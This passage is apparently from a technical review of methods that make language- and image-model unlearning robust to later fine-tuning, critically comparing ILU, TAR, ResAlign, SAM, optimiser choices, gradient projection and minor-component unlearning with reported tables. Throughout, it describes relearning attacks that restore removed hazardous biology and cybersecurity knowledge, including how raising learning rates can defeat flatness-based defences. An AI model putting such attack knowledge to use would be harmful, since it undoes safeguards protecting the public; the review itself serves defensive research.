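| NPO + ILU | 0.73 | 0.70 | 118 |

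TAR took about five days to reach the same robust accuracy that ILU reached in about two hours. ILU still took nearly eight times as long as NPO. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations during unlearning, was much faster but helped less.

This test does not show that ILU can replace TAR, which was designed to withstand training on hazardous text. The benign fine-tuning used here did much less damage, so any advantage of TAR would have been hard to see. A fair comparison would also test ILU against the attacks TAR was designed to withstand.

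### What the task vectors show

Wang and colleagues explain ILU's robustness with task vectors, which are differences between two sets of weights. The unlearning vector runs from the original model to the unlearned one. The ordinary fine-tuning vector runs from the original model to its fine-tuned version, and the later update runs from the unlearned model to its fine-tuned version. Two vectors point in the same direction if their cosine is 1 and in opposite directions if it is −1.

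| Vectors compared | NPO | NPO + ILU |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning and ordinary fine-tuning | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| Later update and unlearning | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| Later update and ordinary fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.36 |

With ILU, later fine-tuning no longer partly reverses the unlearning, as it does after NPO. The fine-tuning update is almost at right angles to the unlearning vector, so the model can learn the new task without moving back along that vector.

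The last row is harder to explain this way, because Wang and colleagues also treat alignment with the ordinary fine-tuning vector as a sign that unlearning is being reversed, and ILU does worse than NPO by that standard. Cosines also don't measure the length of an update, so a long one with a cosine of −0.1 could undo more unlearning than a short one with a cosine of −0.4.

ILU may work partly as a better retain loss. By keeping the model's confidence on GSM8K reasonable, the penalty may steer unlearning away from changes that damage ordinary tasks, which later fine-tuning would otherwise have to repair. The weaker opposition in the first row of cosines, −0.64 compared with −0.92, fits this explanation. Adding GSM8K's ordinary training loss to the retain loss, without the penalty, would test this explanation, but Wang and colleagues report no such control.

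### One proxy dataset or several

ILU performed at least as well with GSM8K alone as with GSM8K, AGNews and WinoGrande together, but in ResAlign's ablation, varied data produced most of the total gain. Each study changed more than the number of datasets, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The two ILU versions performed similarly. With RMU, both lost 0.03 of forget quality during fine-tuning. On the three tasks that neither version used in training (SST-2, MNLI and QQP), the three-dataset version scored slightly higher, at 0.65 against 0.64. With NPO, the one-dataset version led by 0.04, but it had already led by 0.03 before fine-tuning. The additional datasets therefore seem to have weakened NPO's unlearning more than its robustness.

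Also, ILU with one dataset already prevented most of the damage from fine-tuning, so extra data could hardly improve on it. Fine-tuning still did a lot of damage to the version of ResAlign with fixed data, so varied data could still help a lot. A harder test, such as relearning, might show a difference between the two versions of ILU.

The penalties also differ. ResAlign's simulated runs end at different weights for different data, and each end point may reveal another way for harmful images to return. ILU's penalty reduces each dataset to one number about the model's confidence. If correcting the model's confidence on one dataset also improves it on others, a second dataset would add little. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that AGNews or WinoGrande alone also worked better than all three datasets together.

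The unsafe images in ResAlign's varied data may also account for part of its gain, whereas ILU's three datasets are unrelated to hazardous biology. When Wang and colleagues used the forget set in the penalty, ILU did worse than with GSM8K. They explain that unlearning lowers accuracy on the forget set, while the penalty may raise it again. In the two-class example, a model that is confidently wrong has a penalty of 3.103, which would push it back towards guessing. ResAlign avoids this conflict because it uses unsafe images to simulate an attack and then penalises the resulting harm.

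Wang and colleagues suggest that using several datasets makes optimisation harder, since the unlearning update has to be compatible with all of them. NPO's MMLU score fell from 55.5 to 51.7, which supports this, but RMU's hardly fell. The batch sizes may also have contributed. The one-dataset version used 48 examples per step, and the three-dataset version used 16 from each dataset. Squaring an average over a small batch adds an error of about $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the variance between examples and $n$ is the batch size. If the datasets vary equally, three batches of 16 add nine times as much error as one batch of 48.

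This extra error acts like a larger penalty, and ILU is sensitive to the penalty's weight $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues report that weights above 0.1 can weaken forgetting, while 0.05 gave too little protection in one test. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the error by multiplying derivatives from two independent batches, a step that Wang and colleagues do not mention.

Model type could matter too, but no experiment has applied either method to both language and image models. The evidence supports using one dataset for ILU under mild benign fine-tuning, but it doesn't support removing varied data from methods that simulate fine-tuning.

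### Invariance with a single environment

With one dataset, "invariance" no longer has its original meaning. A model trained on photographs from one country can satisfy IRM's constraint by recognising grass, because there is no second country where grass correlates differently with the label. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear models requires more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments, where $d$ is the number of input features and $r$ the rank of the representation. Even in the most favourable case, $r=d$, this means at least two. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) adds that IRMv1's guarantee requires more environments than there are misleading correlations.

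Adding training environments does not always solve the problem. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) study a task with two clues to a binary label. The first clue is wrong 10% of the time everywhere. The second is wrong 20% or 25% of the time in training and 90% of the time in the test. The squared-error loss in the test is 0.28 for ordinary training, 0.18 for the full IRM objective and 0.38 for the form with a fixed scalar, which IRMv1 approximates. The scalar form therefore does worse than ordinary training. Adding similar training environments does not change this, because the scalar condition also admits predictors that rely on the second clue.

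*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, for non-linear models, a classifier can come extremely close to the best value of the IRM objective and still do worse than chance in sufficiently different environments. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023), which shares authors with the ILU paper, also acknowledges large gaps between the IRM ideal and its practical versions.

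These results concern classifiers that predict the same kind of label in every environment, so they don't show that ILU fails. But they do mean that IRM's theory doesn't guarantee that ILU will be robust to unseen fine-tuning. Kamath and colleagues prove that the scalar form's invariance can extend to unseen environments, but their proof assumes that the environments vary smoothly and that training covers a continuous range of them. A handful of unrelated language tasks doesn't meet these conditions, so the case for ILU depends on its experiments.

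### Which settings the experiments varied

ILU's experiments varied the fine-tuning data and the number of epochs. When GSM8K was the proxy dataset, the other five tasks were held out, and forget quality fell only slightly as fine-tuning continued to convergence on the new task. This is good evidence that ILU generalises across benign datasets.

There is much less evidence on other settings. Batch size differed only between GSM8K and the other tasks, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the data. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$ but do not report which rate each run used or how robustness changed with it. If tuning selected lower rates for the ILU models, that alone could have reduced relearning. In the appendix, they do not name the optimiser or schedule, or state whether fine-tuning updated all the weights or used LoRA. ILU does not simulate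 an optimiser or learning rate, so it cannot overfit to one, but these experiments do not show whether it stays robust when the fine-tuning optimiser or learning rate changes.

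## Flat loss surfaces and the optimiser used for unlearning

ResAlign, TAR and ILU require developers to guess a dataset or a pool of settings for later fine-tuning. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) requires less guessing. Fine-tuning with any configuration adds some change $\delta$ to the weights. SAM trains the model to keep the forget loss low for every small $\delta$, so that the loss surface around the unlearned weights is flat.

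### The worst small change

Researchers originally used SAM to make ordinary models more accurate on new data. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to the forget loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta;D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta;D_r).$$

The inner maximisation finds the weight change $\delta$, of length at most $\rho$, that undoes the most forgetting. The retain loss doesn't include $\delta$, so the model only has to keep its general abilities at its unperturbed weights.

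Finding the exact worst change would require a training run of its own. Fan and colleagues instead treat the forget loss near $\theta$ as a straight slope. The worst change then points directly uphill and uses the whole radius:

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2}.$$

Each unlearning step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the forget loss and shift the weights by $\delta^*$.
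2. Compute the gradient of the forget loss again at the shifted weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the retain loss at the original weights.
4. Update the original weights with the gradients from parts 2 and 3, and discard the shift.

The update ignores the dependence of $\delta^*$ on $\theta$, the same first-order shortcut that TAR uses. SAM is in effect a one-step simulated attack in which the attacker maximises the forget loss.

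NPO's gradient shrinks once the forgotten answer becomes improbable. SAM measures the gradient at a fixed distance $\rho$ from the current weights, where the answer may be more probable, so unlearning can continue after ordinary NPO has nearly stopped.

For small $\rho$, the loss at the shifted weights is approximately

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2,$$

so SAM penalises the slope of the forget loss. Fan and colleagues go further and argue that training also removes curvature. The gradient of the penalty is $\rho Hv$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the forget loss and $v$ is the uphill direction, and they conclude that $Hv$ goes to zero. This doesn't follow. Ignoring the retain loss, training on this approximation stops where $\rho Hv=-\nabla\ell_f$, so $Hv$ becomes small only if the slope does.

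### What the radius can guarantee

If the forget loss stays below some value for every weight change of length $\rho$ or less, it stays below that value after any fine-tuning run that ends within $\rho$ of the unlearned weights. The data, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps would matter only through how far from the unlearned weights the run ends. The guarantee would therefore cover configurations that nobody had thought of, which a simulated pool can't offer.

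SAM as Fan and colleagues implement it doesn't provide the guarantee, since it checks one point within the radius and another could be worse. The radius is also tiny. They use $\rho=0.01$ by default, and their main model, Zephyr-7B, has about seven billion weights. Adam's first step moves almost every weight by the learning rate, so at a rate of $10^{-5}$ its total length is about

$$10^{-5}\times\sqrt{7\times10^{9}}\approx0.84.$$

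A single ordinary step is therefore 84 times as long as the radius, and at $10^{-6}$ it is still eight times as long. Beyond the radius, the objective does not limit how quickly the forgotten knowledge returns.

The damage from a weight change also depends on its direction. Where the loss is roughly linear, a change with a cosine of 0.01 to the worst direction has to be 100 times as long to do the same damage. Benign fine-tuning might therefore move the weights far outside SAM's radius without harm. Deliberate relearning moves them in a direction much closer to the worst one. If SAM resists relearning, the forget loss must have stayed low well outside the region that SAM trained on, and only experiments can show whether that happens.

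### Results against relearning

Fan and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biology material from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on a few forget-set examples and averaged the results over five random draws. They tested SAM with NPO, RMU and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The table gives forget quality, which is about 0.36 for the original model.

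| Method | MMLU (%) | Before relearning | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO + SAM | 42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Gradient difference | 43 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Gradient difference + SAM | 46 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 57 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| RMU + SAM | 57 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

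SAM clearly delays relearning for NPO and gradient difference, but relearning with 60 examples still removes about three-quarters of the effect of NPO with SAM. Three passes over 20 examples remove only about half as much, although the model also trains on 60 examples in total. If the batch size was the same, both runs took the same number of steps and probably moved the weights about as far. The variety of the data therefore seems to matter as well as the distance the weights move, and a guarantee based on distance alone would not account for that variety.

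The MMLU column shows how much general knowledge the model loses in this unlearning. Wang and colleagues measured 58% for the original Zephyr-7B, so NPO lowered the score by about 14 points even without SAM.

RMU gained little from SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, while relearning can change all of them. Their version of SAM for RMU shifts the weights in layers 1 to 7, and it resisted relearning better than a version that shifts only layers 5 to 7. SAM therefore depends on an assumption about which weights relearning will change, even though it simulates no optimiser or learning rate.

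The RMU result also conflicts with the relearning test by Wang and colleagues, who measured 0.60 for RMU with SAM rather than 0.40, using the same model and number of examples. The learning rate or the tuning of SAM could explain the difference, which is as large as most of the effects in either study.

Other ways of smoothing the forget loss also helped NPO, but less. After three passes over 20 examples, the scores were:

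- 0.52 with a penalty on curvature along the gradient
- 0.43 with a penalty on the gradient's length
- 0.43 with weights averaged over the last part of training
- 0.42 with randomised smoothing, which averages the loss over random changes to the weights

After one pass over 60 examples, these four scored between 0.40 and 0.43, hardly above NPO alone.

On MUSE, relearning brought back most of the text even with SAM. The verbatim score for the news articles rose from 0 to 51.5, compared with 56.6 without SAM and 58.3 for the original model. SAM did somewhat better on the Harry Potter novels, where Fan and colleagues also varied the radius. Retained knowledge in this table is the model's question-answering score on the retain set before relearning.

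| Radius | Retained knowledge | Verbatim score after relearning | Question score after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAM | 34.7 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| 0.001 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 42.5 |
| 0.01 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 38.3 |
| 0.1 | 23.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

Both forget scores were zero before relearning at every radius, although Fan and colleagues conclude that a radius of 0.1 prevents the model from forgetting effectively. At 0.1, the largest radius, the model instead lost a third of its retained knowledge. Developers therefore can't simply enlarge the radius until it covers ordinary fine-tuning, since 0.1 is much shorter than one Adam step at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

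SAM also helped when the model was fine-tuned on 60 examples from AGNews, GSM8K or SST-2. This is encouraging because unlearning with SAM did not use any of these datasets, but 60 examples are a very mild test of benign fine-tuning.

Fan and colleagues support their explanation with plots in which the forget-set loss changes sharply around the NPO model and gently around the SAM model. The plots vary the weights along two random directions. In a model this size, a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the direction relearning takes, with a typical cosine of 0.00001. The loss can therefore look flat in such a plot and still be steep along the relearning direction.

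### ResAlign's curvature argument

Li, Gu and colleagues use flatness to explain why ResAlign works. Their Proposition 1 states that minimising ResAlign's extra term, the harm regained after fine-tuning, is approximately the same as minimising the trace of the harmful loss's Hessian:

$$\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_h(A(\theta,C))-L_h(\theta)\big]\approx\arg\min_\theta\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2L_h(\theta)\big).$$

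The trace is the sum of the curvatures along all the axes of weight space. The result is meant as a qualitative insight and depends on strong assumptions.

Let $\xi$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, $g$ the gradient of the harmful loss and $H$ its Hessian. For a small change,

$$L_h(\theta+\xi)-L_h(\theta)\approx g^\top\xi+\tfrac12\,\xi^\top H\xi.$$

If $\xi$ averages to zero and has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, with no correlation between directions, the gradient term cancels and the average becomes $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H)$. Li, Gu and colleagues assume that $\xi$ is small and is a scaled "unit random variable". The result also needs the zero average and the lack of a preferred direction. For a change with average $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the expected harm is instead

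$$g^\top m+\tfrac12\,m^\top Hm+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma).$$

Fine-tuning has preferred directions because it follows the gradient of the new data. The partial reversal that Wang and colleagues measured after NPO could not happen by chance in so many dimensions. They studied a language model, but fine-tuning an image model also follows gradients.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the direction of the weight change matters. Suppose the harmful loss has a curvature of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along the other, and fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1.

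| Change of 0.1 along | Increase in harmful loss |
|---|---|
| The axis with curvature 10 | 0.05 |
| The axis with curvature 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| A direction with gradient 1 and no curvature | 0.1 |

The trace is 10.1 for both axes, yet one user regains 100 times as much harm as the other. The gradient adds more to the loss than either curvature, and the trace doesn't include it. The approximation requires a small change, and the smaller the change, the more the gradient matters relative to the curvature. For a change of 0.01, the gradient adds 0.01 to the loss, while curvature along the steeper axis adds only 0.0005.

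ResAlign's default harmful loss uses gradient ascent and has no lower limit, so there is no reason to expect ResAlign to end at a minimum of that loss, where the gradient would vanish.

A low trace doesn't imply flatness either, because negative curvatures reduce the trace. Curvatures of 10 and −10 give a trace of zero, but a change of 0.1 along the first axis still raises the loss by 0.05. Changing the second curvature to −30 would lower the trace to −20 without making the loss any flatter along the first axis.

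Negative curvature is especially relevant to ResAlign because its harmful loss is the ordinary denoising loss on unsafe images with the sign reversed. Lowering the trace of the harmful loss's Hessian therefore raises the total curvature of the ordinary loss, which someone deliberately relearning nudity would minimise. Taken literally, Proposition 1 describes a more sharply curved surface for relearning, not a flatter one.

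The proposition also leaves out what distinguishes ResAlign from adding random noise. If $\xi$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, a change in the starting weights changes the fine-tuned weights by the same amount, so the Jacobian is $I$ and the implicit hypergradient serves no purpose. The choice of simulated data wouldn't matter either, yet varied data produced most of ResAlign's improvement. A simple test would be to replace the simulated runs with random changes to the weights. If flatness under random changes explained ResAlign's success, this much faster method should work about as well.

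### Unlearning with a less precise optimiser

In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the unlearning losses the same and changed the optimiser the developer uses to minimise them, not the one a user later chooses for fine-tuning. They found that optimisers with less precise gradient information often produced more robust unlearning.

They tried two kinds of imprecision. The sign-based optimisers signSGD and signAdam keep only the sign of each component of the usual update, so every weight moves by the same amount. Zeroth-order optimisers don't compute gradients at all. They shift the weights by a small amount $\mu$ along random directions $u_i$, forwards and backwards, and compare the losses:

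$$\widehat{\nabla}f(\theta)=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(\theta+\mu u_i)-f(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i.$$

On average, this estimate is proportional to the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average of $f$ over random changes to the weights. A zeroth-order optimiser therefore applies randomised smoothing without needing a different objective. Lang and colleagues argue that this makes the unlearned model more tolerant of later changes.

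Their explanation for sign-based optimisers is less convincing. They say that rounding works as a "denoiser" by mapping perturbed weights onto the same discrete values. But the optimiser rounds its own updates during unlearning, and nothing rounds the changes a user makes afterwards. The relearning results also give this explanation little support, since signSGD and signAdam beat Adam only occasionally. The benefits of these optimisers appeared mainly after quantisation, which stores the finished model's weights with fewer bits.

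Models unlearned with a zeroth-order optimiser resisted relearning much better, but they had forgotten less to begin with. The table shows NPO's results on the Harry Potter novels before any further changes to the model.

| Optimiser | Verbatim score | Question score | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Adam | 0 | 0 | 53.7 |
| signSGD | 0 | 0 | 44.5 |
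| signAdam | 0 | 0 | 35.9 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 | 23.9 | 36.6 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 54.8 |

Lang and colleagues propose the hybrid in the last row, which alternates between equally long blocks of Adam and zeroth-order steps and ends with a zeroth-order block. Adam makes the model forget thoroughly, and the noisier zeroth-order steps are meant to move it to a more stable region of the loss surface. Blocks of 5, 20 or 100 steps worked about equally well. Using twice as many Adam steps as zeroth-order steps weakened robustness, and the opposite ratio slightly weakened forgetting.

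On WMDP, Lang and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on 40 forget-set examples for increasing numbers of passes. With both RMU and NPO, the hybrid kept accuracy on hazardous questions lower than Adam, signAdam or SAM did. The zeroth-order optimiser looked worse than the others before relearning but did better than even the hybrid after more passes.

The pattern was similar on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, where the model had to forget a tenth of the authors. Zeroth-order unlearning was again weaker at first. As relearning continued, the models unlearned with the zeroth-order or hybrid method assigned the forgotten answers lower probability than the model unlearned with Adam. The hybrid had the best balance of forgetting and robustness.

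However, the optimisers did not run under equal conditions. For NPO on WMDP, Adam ran for 150 steps at learning rates between $5\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. The hybrid ran for up to 400 steps at rates between $10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$, so up to 200 of its steps used Adam, apparently at higher rates. Some of the hybrid's robustness may therefore come from longer and stronger unlearning. Running Adam alone for as long and at the same rates would help separate this effect from that of the choice of optimiser.

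Damage to the model may also explain part of the robustness. With RMU on WMDP, the average score on three tests of general ability was 53.4 for Adam, 48.9 for the hybrid and 41.5 for the zeroth-order optimiser. With NPO the order reversed, and Adam scored lowest at 33.1. Less precise optimisers therefore don't always harm general ability more. But the RMU results don't show whether the zeroth-order model resists relearning hazardous biology in particular or has become worse at many things.

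The published figures for the Harry Potter novels also need careful interpretation. Lang and colleagues list question scores "with attack" of 34.8 for Adam, 16.4 for the zeroth-order optimiser and 0 for the hybrid. In the same column, the original model's score falls from 59.4 to 36.8, which would be strange after training on the text that the questions cover. The accompanying loss of retained knowledge matches what they describe for quantisation, so these numbers may not measure relearning. Their plots show separate relearning results, in which the hybrid beats both Adam and SAM.

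The hybrid is faster than SAM because SAM computes an extra gradient at every step. Unlearning the novels with NPO took 22 minutes with the hybrid, 36 with SAM and 19 with Adam.

### Separate basins and averaged models

Lang and colleagues suspect that zeroth-order optimisation leads to a different basin, a separate low region of the loss surface. They tested this by mixing the weights of two unlearned models in varying proportions. Mixtures of Adam and sign-based models all behaved alike, so these models seem to share a basin, while the behaviour of Adam and zeroth-order mixtures varied. But the zeroth-order model had forgotten less, so the scores had to change with the proportions even if the two models shared a basin.

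*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) uses a better criterion, counting a barrier only where a forget score becomes worse than at both ends of the path. It also allows curved paths with a trained midpoint. The largest barrier was 3.0 between two models trained with first-order optimisers, 1.2 between two trained with second-order optimisers, and 8.1 between one model from each group. This supports the idea that the optimiser can determine which basin the model reaches, but it doesn't show which basin is more robust.

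Averaging models along a path without barriers is one way to find flatter regions. Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of five models, the two at the ends of such a path and three spaced along it, and then fine-tuned the result on general Wikipedia text. The averaged model kept its unlearning of WMDP's cybersecurity material much better than an ordinary NPO model did, which they attribute to a smoother loss surface.

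Averaging also lowered WMDP accuracy before fine-tuning, from 24.1% to 21.5%. Both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the drop isn't evidence of more thorough forgetting, although Cheng and Amiri present it as an improvement. The robustness result is more interesting, but it covers only one benign dataset, Wikipedia. In the relearning tests by Fan and colleagues, averaging the weights from one training run helped only at first. Averaging along a path between separate runs might do better, but the Wikipedia test doesn't measure how well it would resist training on forget data.

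Cheng and Amiri also found that models in the same basin can differ in ways that the forget scores don't measure. Along one path between RMU models, the scores for remembering BBC articles hardly changed while a measure of privacy leakage ranged from −100 to 100, so a surface that is flat for one measure of forgetting can be steep for another.

### Do flat surfaces help the attacker?

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* uses convergence theory, which studies how quickly optimisers reach a minimum, to argue that reducing curvature alone is unlikely to prevent harmful fine-tuning. A flatter loss surface allows larger stable learning rates.

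The two curvatures from the earlier example show that flatness protects against a fixed learning rate but not against an attacker who adjusts it. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature. For a curvature of 10 the limit is 0.2, and a rate of 0.1 reaches the minimum in one step. For a curvature of 0.1, the same rate covers only 1% of the remaining distance per step. But the limit is now 20, so the attacker can raise the rate to 10 and again reach the minimum in one step.

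This is a serious objection to SAM as a defence against deliberate relearning, because the attacker's loss is closely related to the loss that SAM flattened. In the paper's relearning tests, adding SAM to NPO made little difference at most learning rates.

The objection is weaker for benign fine-tuning. Someone who trains a model on mathematics chooses a learning rate that suits the task, and the curvature of the mathematics loss limits that rate. SAM flattens the loss on the forget set. When Fan and colleagues plotted the loss on the retain set, it looked much the same with and without SAM, so SAM may not change which learning rates ordinary users can choose.

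An attacker can't always raise the learning rate freely. A step that is safe on a flat forget loss can still be too large for the steeper losses on other tasks, and so damage the model's other abilities. This limits an attacker who wants a capable model, and not just one that recites the forgotten material. The protection depends on how far relearning can avoid the steep directions, so tests would have to raise the learning rate while measuring both the forgotten knowledge and general ability.

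## Removing the knowledge itself rather than guarding against its return

Simulated fine-tuning and flat loss surfaces are meant to protect weights that may still contain the forgotten knowledge. Another group of methods tries to leave less knowledge to recover by choosing more carefully what unlearning changes in the network. These methods don't simulate fine-tuning, so they can't overfit to a proxy optimiser, learning rate or number of steps, though their protection can still depend on the settings used in later fine-tuning. The surest way to leave nothing behind is to train a model that never learns the material, but this takes far more compute.

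### Projecting the unlearning updates

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* hardens an image model after another method, such as ESD, has erased a concept. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose concepts to keep that look like the erased one. For a golf ball, these include a ping-pong ball, a pearl, a marble and an egg.
2. Run the model on prompts for these concepts and record the input vectors that reach each layer.
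3. Find the main directions among those vectors, keeping enough of them to cover a share $\gamma$ of the vectors' total squared length. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto these directions, which span the "retain subspace".
4. Train for another 100 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, replacing each layer's gradient $G$ with $G-GP$.

Let $\Delta$ be the total change that step 4 makes to a layer. With plain gradient steps, $\Delta P=0$, so the layer's output stays the same for any input in the retain subspace. This protects the concepts the developer wants to keep.

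The paper also claims that later fine-tuning "cannot undo the achieved erasure", which doesn't follow. The procedure projects its own gradients, but users will train with ordinary ones. In a linear layer, an ordinary gradient is a sum of terms $e\,r^\top$, where $r$ is an input vector from the user's data and $e$ is the error signal at the output. Such a gradient is certain to leave $\Delta$ intact only if

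$$G_{\text{user}}(I-P)=0,$$

which in general requires every input from the user's data to lie in the retain subspace. With $\gamma=0.7$, up to 30% of the squared length of the retain prompts' own inputs lies outside it, so even training on those prompts would break the condition.

The paper attributes revival to updates inside the retain subspace, so preventing revival would require the opposite condition, $G_{\text{user}}P=0$. Only an update of zero satisfies both conditions.

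Training on a different input can restore much of a layer's response to an erased concept, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the weights start at $(1,1)$, the retain input is $(1,0)$, and hardening changes the weights to $(1,0)$. The output for the retain input stays at 1, while the output for an erased concept with input $(0.6,0.8)$ falls from 1.4 to 0.6. A user then trains on the input $(0.8,0.6)$ with a target of 1.4, the original weights' output for that input. One gradient step on half the squared error, at a learning rate of 1, changes the weights to $(1.48,0.36)$. The erased concept's output rises to 1.18, recovering 72% of the lost response.

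Whether the protection works therefore has to be tested. The paper fine-tuned hardened models of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in ten stages, using images whose subjects were progressively less related to the erased concept. It counted a concept as revived when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and a score for how well the images matched the prompt also passed a threshold. Without hardening, Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth stage in the ESD-u model. With hardening it never returned, although the classifier recognised it in up to 28.6% of images, close to the 30% threshold. Hardening delayed the golf ball's return from the first stage to the fourth. Meta-Unlearning did better on the golf ball and worse on Van Gogh, and took about two hours to train, compared with six minutes for the projection.

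These results also depended on $\gamma$. Van Gogh's style returned at the eighth stage when $\gamma$ was 0.3 or 0.9, so full protection required a value that the researchers had picked using the same test. The tests varied the images but not the optimiser or learning rate. For ESD models, hardening also adds 100 steps of ESD training, which might account for some of the gain. Running those steps without the projection would show how much of the gain they explain.

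When the retain concepts were other sports balls instead of objects that look like golf balls, the golf ball returned at the second stage. Similar-looking concepts may work better because the projection keeps the unlearning away from features that golf balls share with pearls and eggs, and so concentrates it on what is specific to golf balls. Later training on other round, white objects would then be less likely to reverse it. This seems more likely than the paper's explanation, that similar-looking concepts cover more of the directions through which a golf ball could return, because nothing blocks those directions during later fine-tuning.

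### Targeting minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* explores a similar idea in language models. It analyses the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and finds their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor components.

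The paper explains the difference with a simplified model of training. After $T$ relearning steps, the share of a change along component $k$ that relearning has reversed is approximately

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that component and $c$ grows with the learning rate. Suppose relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it has then reversed only 3%.

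This only delays the reversal, and the later fine-tuning configuration determines for how long. A hundred times as many steps would also reverse 95% of the change along the minor component. The formula assumes gradient descent on a model that behaves almost linearly. Adam enlarges small gradients, so it may shorten the delay. The paper's second argument doesn't depend on the number of steps. Minor components seem to encode details of individual examples, which an attacker can't reconstruct from other examples on the same topic.

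Minor component unlearning (MCU) applies these findings as follows:

1. Compute the average activation on the forget set and the $K-1$ leading principal components.
2. Remove these $K$ directions from the model's current activations.
3. Apply an existing unlearning loss to what remains.

The best results came from MLP Breaking, a loss that pushes the feed-forward layers' outputs on forget-set text to be at right angles to the original outputs. The paper also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant components out of the weight gradients. The relearning attack trained the model for 100 passes over 80% of the forgotten facts and tested it on the other 20%, so the attack could not simply teach the tested answers. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer in per cent, where guessing would give 25.

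| Method | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after | Biosecurity, before | Biosecurity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | | 64.0 | |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

MCU alone helped little. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and adding MCU removed some of the remaining weakness. SAM combined with CIR did better than MCU on cybersecurity and worse on biosecurity. All versions with CIR kept MMLU accuracy within a point of the original model's 65.1%, so their robustness did not come from damaging the model in general.

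The CIR versions had different accuracies before relearning, which could have distorted the comparison. Among versions with nearly equal starting accuracy, MCU still lowered the post-relearning cybersecurity score from 38.9 to 32.6. Removing the dominant directions also worked better than removing the same number of middle or random ones. These results support the explanation, though the gain on biosecurity was only about three points.

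The paper repeated its analysis of dominant and minor components with LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64. The pattern held at every rank, but this experiment used four ordinary unlearning losses without MCU. It shows that the weakness also exists when training uses LoRA, but it did not test whether MCU resists LoRA attacks of different ranks. The tests of MCU itself varied the model family and the forget set. One also changed the attacker's loss so that the attack trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Under this attack, cybersecurity accuracy rose from 25.8% to 28.7% with MCU and CIR, and from 19.1% to 35.8% with CIR alone.

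### Filtering the weight gradient

Two of the researchers behind CIR took the gradient approach further. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, filter the entire unlearning update and apply it once:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on the forget set for one pass, so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour clearly.
2. With the adapter active, add up the gradients that would raise the loss on the forget set, without changing the weights.
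3. For each feed-forward weight matrix, find the 512 strongest directions in this total gradient and shrink them.
4. Apply the filtered gradient in one step and discard the adapter.

In step 3, singular value decomposition writes the gradient as a sum of components of sizes $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, each pairing an input direction with an output direction. The filter multiplies component $i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$ on the input side and again on the output side, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 sizes. This reverses the order of the components by size, so components of sizes 100, 10 and 1 end up with sizes 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

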